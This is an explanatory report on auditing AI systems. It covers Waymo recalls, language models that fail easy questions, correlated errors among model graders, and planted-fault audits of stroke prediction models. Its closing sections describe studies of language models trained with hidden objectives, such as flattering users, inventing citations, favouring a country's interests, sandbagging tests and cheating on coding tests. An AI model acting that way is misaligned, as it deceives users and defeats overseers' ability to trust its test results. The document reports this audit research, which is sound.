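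Waymo has filed other recalls for particular situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns collisions with chains and gates across roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. In 2026 Waymo also recalled software that could take cars into freeway construction zones, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* lists better recognition of those zones among the remedies. An auditor who had thoroughly tested how the cars responded to the towed pickup would not have found any of these problems.

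### A better average with a new kind of error

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures:

| Outcome | Reduction claimed, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes causing any injury | 80% |
| Crashes causing serious injury | 91% |
| Crashes involving pedestrians | 92% |

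Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and they had a lot of driving to draw on, since the company's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. They published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Peer reviewers check a study's method but don't audit the company's records.

A better average is compatible with a new kind of error. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet has 20 over the same distance:

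| Cause of crash | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar causes, such as speeding or inattention | 100 | 15 |
| Misjudging a situation that people find easy | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 100 | 20 |

The fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes, but a quarter of its remaining crashes are of a kind that human drivers never have. An auditor who tested the software only on scenarios taken from the 100 human crashes would find an 85% reduction and miss the five crashes of the new kind. The people at risk may also change. If all five crashes happened at school bus stops, children could be in more danger there even though the roads as a whole had become safer.

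Software may do better than people in cases like a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo car hit her at under 6 mph, causing minor injuries. Waymo estimates, using a model it describes as peer-reviewed, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Safety engineers have long tested for children running into the road, so any sensible audit would include this scenario. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near a school at drop-off time, since a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

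The recalled school-bus fault did not affect Waymo's crash figures, because it caused no collisions. It would also have looked negligible in a count of violations per mile. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all within about seven weeks when its cars probably drove some 14 million miles, which is less than one citation per million miles. For a parent or school district, the more useful figure is how often the cars pass a stopped bus when they meet one.

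Averages also combine different versions of the software. Waymo's cars drove their first 100 million miles before the August release, so the record from those miles could not reveal the fault that release introduced. An auditor would need to report results for each release and test each one on situations the previous version handled correctly.

An auditor can look for new kinds of error by varying ordinary scenes in ways that would not confuse a person, such as turning a towed vehicle around or keeping a bus stopped for longer. But the auditor has to think of each variation, and a rare fault may take a very large number of tests to find, so auditors also need evidence from close monitoring after release. In Austin, much of that evidence came from cameras that the school district controlled.

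### What outsiders could not check

The recall forms include a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank on the form for the school buses, and on the forms for the towed pickup and the gates it contains only "NR". After the pickup recall, NHTSA told the company to file an amended report with details of the component involved.

The school-bus filing is more informative than its blank space suggests, because Waymo explained the mechanism under another heading. A reader can follow that explanation without understanding the rest of the software, which shows that a fault in a complex system can be described briefly. But Waymo did not explain why the new prediction method misjudged these encounters, or why pre-release tests did not catch the problem.

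NHTSA can demand much more information than the public sees. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency required Waymo to provide videos of each incident and the paths the software had planned for the car and predicted for other road users. It also asked for an explanation of each decision, and for further data wherever the video was not enough to interpret the car's behaviour. Waymo could face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to respond properly.

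This is wider access than any outside researcher has had, but Waymo can ask the agency to keep business information confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's public summary of the recall query marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Anyone could understand that number, so secrecy rather than complexity keeps outsiders from using it.

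Without such figures, nobody outside can properly test Peña's claim that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. At the older rate of 10,000 violations a year, human drivers in Austin would commit about 5,000 in half a school year. Waymo's cars committed 24 in roughly that time, or about 0.5% as many, so they did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses. If human violations have since fallen, that share would have to be higher. An auditor would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars had encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA requested that figure for every vehicle.

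## Language models that pass exams and fail easy questions

Most exams for people assume that a candidate who answers the hard questions can also answer the easy ones. A driving examiner does not check whether a learner knows that a towed truck will follow the truck pulling it, because anyone who can merge into fast traffic almost certainly knows this.

Developers encourage this inference about language models by testing them with human exams. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and follow instructions. But some models that do well on exams also advise a person who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash because it is only 100 metres away.

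### What an exam assumes

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out when the inference holds. They treat a person's grasp of a concept as a function f that sorts examples into valid and invalid. For the concept of a haiku, the correct function f* accepts poems with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Let F_h be the set of all the functions that people actually hold, right or wrong. A good exam is a small set of questions S, which the researchers call a keystone, such that:

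if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Such exams are possible because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

Models may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. A model with such a misunderstanding can answer every exam question correctly and still apply the concept incorrectly elsewhere. Exams written for people are especially likely to miss these errors because examiners choose the questions to expose human mistakes.

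A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same exam. The score is weaker evidence of how well the model will do other work, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

To test whether models have such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then gave each model three kinds of task that used the concepts it had defined correctly:

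| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 27% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not fit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper reports 0.55 for the first task because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means guessing. The table gives the error rates before doubling, and on that scale guessing would score 50%.

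In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly said so. Someone who saw only the explanation would have assumed that the model could find a rhyme.

To address the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test, the researchers simulated a stricter exam that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed it were only modestly more reliable on further examples.

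A more serious weakness is that they did not measure how people perform on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but some of the tasks are hard for people too. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. The classification errors are therefore better evidence of non-human misunderstanding than the failures to produce an example.

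Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models gave consistent answers. They asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that was not an example, and asked separately whether what it produced was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so less than 2% of the time. An auditor can run this test with black-box access and no answer key. But a model that is consistently wrong will also pass, so passing does not prove that a model understands the concept.

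### What people expect a model to get right

When a model misapplies a concept, the error does the most harm where people don't expect it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people predict where a model will succeed. They asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

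Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that were more likely to. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates, and it predicted more changes after a wrong answer than after a right one.

A more capable model can give worse results in use because of how people generalise about its abilities. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. People may use the first only for arithmetic, where it is always right. If they use the second equally for all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

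To measure this effect, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched what eight models could do. Let b be a person's estimated probability that the model will answer correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score for one question is:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone for whom an error costs α times as much as a correct answer gains should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, this threshold is 50%, and if α is 99, it is 99%. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers found:

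| Confidence required before using the model | Alpaca 7B, a small model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when errors were penalized lightly and lowest when they were penalized most heavily. The gap in the bottom row is small, and the estimates of b came from the model trained on the survey, not directly from people. The survey is from 2024 or earlier, and people may have since learned more about where models fail.

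*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. An auditor with the same expectation would see little reason to test easy questions after a model did well on hard ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a finding by Raux and Dreyfuss that people lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after an error on an easy task than on a hard one. But the difference can be modest. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system for spotting people near railway tracks. They deducted about 30 points when it missed someone barely visible, and only about 12 more when the person was easy to see. Auditors should therefore decide before testing how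 heavily to penalize errors on easy cases.

### Measuring whether people and models fail on the same cases

Two Waymo cars tend to err on the same cases because they run the same software, so their error consistency is high. To measure error consistency between a person and a model, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, written κ, which discounts the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce:

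κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two decision makers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, then:

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases, 0 means their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

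Suppose a person and a model each answer 1,000 cases, and each gets 900 right. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If their errors are independent, the results will be about:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 810 | 90 |
| **Person wrong** | 90 | 10 |

Observed agreement is also 0.82, so κ is 0. An auditor who tests only the 100 cases that the person finds hard will see 10 of the model's 100 errors and miss the other 90. The auditor will still get the error rate right, because the model fails on 10% of both the hard and the easy cases, but won't learn that most of the errors are on cases a person would answer correctly.

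With these accuracies, the person and the model share 10 + 90κ errors. If κ is 0.33, they share about 40, and the auditor misses 60.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and a standard network. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system did no better, at 0.066. The κ between the two networks was 0.711, so they shared far more errors with each other than with people.

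Language models can also differ from people in which questions they get right. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared a human baseline with AI agents that searched collections of documents to answer 500 questions. Their overall accuracy was similar, but agreement between the human baseline and each agent was low (κ of 0.06 to 0.24). The agents missed some questions that the human baseline got right, and most models reliably answered 24 of the 86 questions that it got wrong.

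An auditor needs data from many cases and several people to interpret κ. In the example of 1,000 cases, chance alone would usually produce about 5 to 16 shared errors. A κ of 0.07 corresponds to 16, so it would be barely distinguishable from chance. People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, found that κ between pairs of its ten human observers ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so when a model disagrees with one person, that person may simply be unusual.

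Labels such as "beginner" and "expert" are a poor substitute for this comparison. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models and five French speakers on a French trivia quiz. On the topics that models found hardest, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, but the models were close to guessing at every level, so beginner questions were no easier for a model unfamiliar with the topic.

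An auditor also cannot safely rely on a model to identify which questions people find easy. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty estimates correlated at only 0.34 with the difficulty students experienced, lower than the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the student data.

### Which easy failures remain in newer models

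In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models still made errors at every level of difficulty, even after becoming larger and better at following instructions. Developers have since replaced the models in that study and those that Mancoridis and Vafa tested, so the old error rates do not describe current models. Tests published in 2026 still find failures on easy questions, though some of these failures have become easier to prevent.

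The car-wash question shows how much depends on the prompt, the text that a model receives. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated it with the newer Sonnet 4.6. Both used 20 trials for each version of the prompt:

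| Model | Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Question alone | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Added facts about the user, the car and where it is parked | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Added instruction to state the situation and task before answering | 85% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The reasoning instruction alone | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The same instruction inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products | 0% and 30% |

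Sonnet 4.6 also answered correctly in all 100 further trials with the short instruction. An auditor who tested only the short instruction would conclude that the fault was gone, but a customer using a product with a longer prompt could still encounter it every time.

For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions with a similar trap. Each asks for a plan or calculation that makes no sense, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes numbers that can prompt arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of questions. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5% and the worst model in 8.8%. Models failed more often when questions contained more irrelevant numbers.

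These figures do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that a strong model had already failed. They also did not test people. In some failures, a model pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway. When the researchers removed the story and asked four of the models about the relevant fact, the models got more than 90% of these cases right. A short instruction to check first whether the task was possible also considerably helped the two models they tried it on. The models therefore often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it, which resembles the gap between defining and applying a concept. Testing them on the facts alone would not have revealed this fault.

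The clearest comparison with people comes from vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual questions, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 right (about 11%), and Claude Fable 5 got 3 (about 4%). The tasks were unusual and the human group was small, but neither explains a gap this large.

Other failures have shrunk or disappeared. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on varied versions of the same instructions. On word limits, GPT-5, the stronger model, fell from 96.0% on the usual measure to 88.0% on a stricter one that required reliability across the variations. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, was much more sensitive to wording, falling from 83.1% to 40.0%.

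*BrainBench* (2026) asked eight Claude and GPT models 100 questions designed to be trivially easy for people. All eight answered the same ten questions correctly every time, and none ever answered another three correctly. Some categories contained questions of both kinds, so a model's success on one trick question is weak evidence that it will answer a similar-looking one correctly. The study had no formal human baseline, so the three unsolved questions may have been harder for people than intended.

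### When a second model is a poor checker

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers often use one language model to grade another. This works badly if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

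Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing an underlying design or being similar in size also made agreement on wrong answers more common. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. A model used as a grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them. It also marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong itself, which led it to underrate more accurate models.

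The same problem affects newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 92% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. The models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one judge.

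Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

These three judges' votes contain as much independent evidence as about 1.4 fully independent votes (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)). This figure does not predict how often the majority will be right. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from one company.

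Errors were much less correlated between leading models and smaller ones whose weights anyone can download, at 0.07. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they make poor checkers for a different reason. An illustrative comparison uses these correlations. A model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, and the auditor queries every answer on which a checker disagrees:

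| Checker | Errors found, out of 100 | Correct answers queried, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 90 | 90 |
| A person, 90% accurate, with a κ of 0.24 | 68 | 68 |
| A leading model, 90% accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 | 40 | 40 |
| A smaller model, 66% accurate, with a correlation of 0.07 | 56 | 296 |

The leading model misses 60 of the 100 errors, although it looks like the most efficient checker because it raises the fewest queries. The smaller model finds more errors but raises nearly 300 false alarms.

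Adding more models may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not reveal which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive.

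A second model used as a checker is therefore least useful for finding errors that models share but people don't make. An auditor can test a checker before relying on it by counting how many human-confirmed errors it finds. A checker that uses something outside the model, such as a calculator or the text of a statute, may avoid a shared misconception.

### A procedure for finding non-human errors

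An auditor can combine these findings into a procedure that needs only black-box access, a supply of realistic cases and several competent people:

1. Draw cases at random from the system's intended use, and have the people answer them without seeing the system's output. Treat a case as easy if they all get it right.
2. Run the system on both easy and hard cases, with the same prompt, documents and tools that it will have in use. Repeat each case, because a language model can answer the same question differently.
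3. Vary the wording, the order and the irrelevant details, changing one at a time. In some cases, change a relevant detail too, to check that the answer changes when it should.
4. Ask the system to apply important rules as well as state them.
5. Compare its errors with each person's, case by case. Calculate κ, and list every case that the people got right and the system got wrong.
6. Sort the listed errors by features that people ignore, and look for clusters.
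7. Add or remove each suspected feature in new cases, and see whether the answers change.

Auditors need a separate sample of easy cases. If the system fails on 1% of them, an auditor needs to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and many more to find a cluster of failures.

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to mark letters as urgent or not. An auditor tests it on 5,000 letters that caseworkers find easy, and it gets 60 wrong, or 1.2%. The 500 letters that quote a reference number account for 45 of these errors, so the error rate is 9% for those letters and 0.3% for the rest. Caseworkers ignore the reference number, much as radiologists ignore the marker on an X-ray, so nobody would have thought to test its effect.

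The number may not cause the errors, since letters with reference numbers may also be longer or come from people with older claims. The auditor can separate these explanations by removing the number from some letters and adding it to others. The test needs fresh letters because an auditor who checks 200 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten apparent clusters by chance.

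Auditors need to make the same case-by-case comparison after a repair. Wu and colleagues point out that the net change in successes equals the failures corrected minus the successes spoiled. If a new instruction corrects 45 of the 60 errors but causes 30 new ones, the total falls to 45, an apparent improvement of a quarter. But two-thirds of those 45 errors would affect people whose letters the old version handled correctly.

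## Audits of models with planted faults

An auditor who finds one cluster of errors in a benefits office's letters cannot tell how many other clusters the audit missed. One way to find out is to test the audit itself. Someone plants a known fault in a model, and an auditor who does not know what it is examines the model. The share of planted faults that the auditor misses is an estimate of detection risk:

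detection risk ≈ planted faults missed/planted faults

The estimate applies only to faults similar to the planted ones. The test should also include sound models, because an auditor who declared every model faulty would catch every planted fault. Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags in hand X-rays to test explanation tools. Other researchers have since used planted faults to test complete audits, often with a language model as the auditor.

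### Stroke models with known faults

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted faults in models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Each model had 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was unconscious. Half the models predicted death within six months, and the other half predicted death or dependency at six months.

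For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine like Amsterdam's, gradient-boosted trees like Rotterdam's, and a neural network. All eight models ranked later patients by risk about equally well, with AUCs of 0.789 to 0.794. The logistic regressions did as well as any, which supports Rudin's view that complex models often gain little on tabular data with meaningful features.

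The researchers then made three faulty copies of each model, giving 24 faulty models and 8 clean ones. If f(x) is the original model's output for patient x, in log-odds, the faulty copy's output is:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

The added fault, δ, took one of three forms:

| Fault | Effect of δ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted group | Subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
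| Reversed risk factor | Turns the effect of a known risk factor into its opposite | Being unconscious lowers the predicted risk |
| Implausible step | Adds or subtracts 1 above a cut-off | The predicted risk of death drops suddenly above the age of 78 |

Subtracting 1 from the log-odds reduces a predicted risk of 50% to 27%, and one of 20% to about 8%. These faults are material because a doctor who relied on such a prediction could badly underestimate a patient's risk.

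The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. It could write and run code that sent invented patients to a model and returned the predictions, but could not see that model's workings or any patient records. It audited each model three times, in separate sessions. Its instructions included listing problems of the three kinds in the table but did not mention planted faults.

Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the audits, and a program applied them. For example, to identify an under-predicted group, the auditor had to report a group that overlapped enough with the planted one that patients in both made up at least half of the patients in either.

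### What the auditor found, missed and imagined

GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the 72 audits provide only as much evidence as 24 independent tests, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%. The one fault it missed was in a logistic regression that predicted death. Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, which is difficulty perceiving where things are. This was the smallest of the eight reversals, which may be why the auditor missed it.

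Liu and Yang also wrote a script to find the faults, and it found all 24. The comparison favours the script, because they knew which three kinds of fault to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and plan its own search. The script's result also suggests that an auditor who already suspects a particular kind of fault may not need a language model to find it.

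Both methods had few misses, but GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported 1,132 problems, of which the program could check 1,089. A reported group or step passed if its average effect was at least 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang had expected about 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failures:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
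| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True of at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real but small. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, which makes the breakdown less reliable than the 60% figure.

The number of reported problems depended heavily on the kind of model. Audits of logistic regressions listed 1.5 problems on average, while audits of explainable boosting machines listed 22.5. The boosting machine's curves are made of many small steps, and four-fifths of all the reported problems were steps. An audit can therefore list many apparent faults even when people can read the model.

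In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the auditor listed the planted fault first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. Suppose a regulator audits 100 models, of which 10 have a serious fault. At these rates, the auditor would put the fault first for about nine of the 10, but would also report a problem in about 79 of the 90 sound models. The regulator would need a second check to tell the faulty models from the sound ones. This check can also be done with queries, since anyone can send the model more invented patients and measure the reported effect.

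GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model. Its surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for surrogates that an analyst fitted. But its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. As with other explanations, the closer match came with greater length, and a doctor could not take in 128 terms at a glance.

An accurate description of a model can also include patterns that are not true of patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. When Liu and Yang first discarded relationships that did not hold in the training data, 33% of the rest held in the later patients, about the same as the 30% for a conventional statistical search. An auditor who finds an unexpected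 relationship therefore needs patient data to judge whether it is real or noise.

Liu and Yang acknowledge several limits. They tested one auditor on one dataset, which is public and much studied, so GPT-6 Astra may already have known some of the trial's results. The planted faults were large, and the instructions named all three kinds. The audit therefore does not show what a language model would find without being told what kinds of problem to look for.

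All the planted faults also showed up in the models' predictions. Queries alone would not have revealed that the hospital care score had the wrong target, because its predictions of cost were sensible.

### Whether seeing the weights helped

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks. With the weights, its surrogates accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Neither network had a planted fault, so this comparison does not show whether weights help an auditor find one.

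In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In one set of training labels, they under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying relatives home. The network learned to underestimate the risk for this group. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it found the group in all three audits with access to the network's weights and in all three without it.

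Without a calculator, GPT-6 Astra could read networks of a few hundred weights fairly reliably, but not those of 3,457. When given a calculator, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 tests on networks of up to 38,401 weights, including 12 in which it saw only predictions. Liu and Yang concluded that the ability to compute mattered more than access to the weights. Their networks were small and their planted patterns simple, so the result may not apply to a language model with billions of weights.

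### Hidden behaviour in language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, which accept any text as input. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams different levels of access to a model with a hidden objective. The model pursued high scores from its training process in ways its developers would not have wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Teams can differ in skill and method as well as access, so one failure among four is weak evidence about how much access matters.

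They also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough for teams to find models that sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did worse on tests than they could have. Test scores are misleading evidence about such a model because the fault is in how it behaves when tested.

Human teams cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admitted to these behaviours. Haiku investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any guess described the hidden behaviour.

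All the audits included ordinary chat. The overall success rates with some of the additional tools were:

| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied passages for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
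| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal state to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools required no access to the models' internals, but they required more control than an ordinary chat window gives. A regulator who can only type messages to a finished product might get results no better than those in the first row.

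White-box tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate on the easiest group to audit from 40.2% to 46.9%. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone discussed a specific law. Ordinary chat revealed this in only one of 16 audits, while a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words led to the answer in 14. But two black-box tools succeeded in 15. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

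Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A white-box tool highlighted activity related to programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. In another case, summaries of test conversations described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

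These success rates are generous in that the auditor had ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the auditor would wrongly report a fault in a sound model. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is not among the most capable models, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need both white-box access and the development record. They give several reasons:

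- There are too many possible inputs to try, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of.
- An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching blindly.
- An auditor who can retrain a model slightly may uncover abilities that its normal answers do not reveal.
- Queries seldom show what caused a failure, so the owner may train the model on the failed examples and leave the underlying fault in place.

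They also argue that queries can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. The auditor might see no pandering in many conversations and still find it in the next one. It would be stronger evidence if nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative, because the model could then hardly adjust its answers to the user's politics. The auditor would still have to be sure that the information was absent and not merely hard to find.

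Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to queries. They regard black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. An output is direct evidence of what the system does, and the same test works on any model, even after the owner replaces it. Testing outputs also costs less than other audits and does not require the owner to reveal trade secrets. But they agree that queries are not always sufficient, since auditors cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

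The auditor in the stroke audit had more than black-box access, which may explain why the result appears to contradict Casper and colleagues. The instructions specified what kind of model GPT-6 Astra was examining, what the model predicted, which patients the training data came from and what each input meant. Casper and colleagues would count much of this as outside-the-box access. An outsider with only a web form of 25 unlabelled fields would have had a harder task.

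The audit also did not establish that any model was free of faults. GPT-6 Astra was good at finding planted faults but poor at recognising clean models. This is consistent with the claim that queries can reveal faults but cannot rule them out.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better audit report either. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 passages from AI policies. For some reports, it was given evidence from inside another model that had processed the passage. Reviewers rated how well the reports tied their claims to the text, and the average was 4.52 out of 5 with ordinary evidence but 3.25 with internal evidence. When Yoo supplied internal evidence from the wrong passage, 39 of the 60 reports reached largely correct conclusions even though they relied heavily on irrelevant evidence.

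The passages in that experiment contained the answers, so it is not a fair test of faults that only the weights could reveal. But it does show that a reader cannot judge an audit by how much internal evidence it cites.

### Whether a short list of inputs explains the difference

The disagreement may arise because an auditor can search 25 known inputs but not all possible text. Twenty-five inputs form 300 pairs and 2,300 sets of three, and a computer can examine them all quickly. But if a language model receives 20-word messages drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible messages, and an auditor can try only a negligible share of them.

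The stroke auditor could also choose its patients. When Liu and Yang reversed the effect of being unconscious in one model, the change affected fewer than 2% of the trial's patients, yet GPT-6 Astra found the fault every time. It could invent two patients who differed only in whether they were unconscious, so it did not have to wait for a rare patient.

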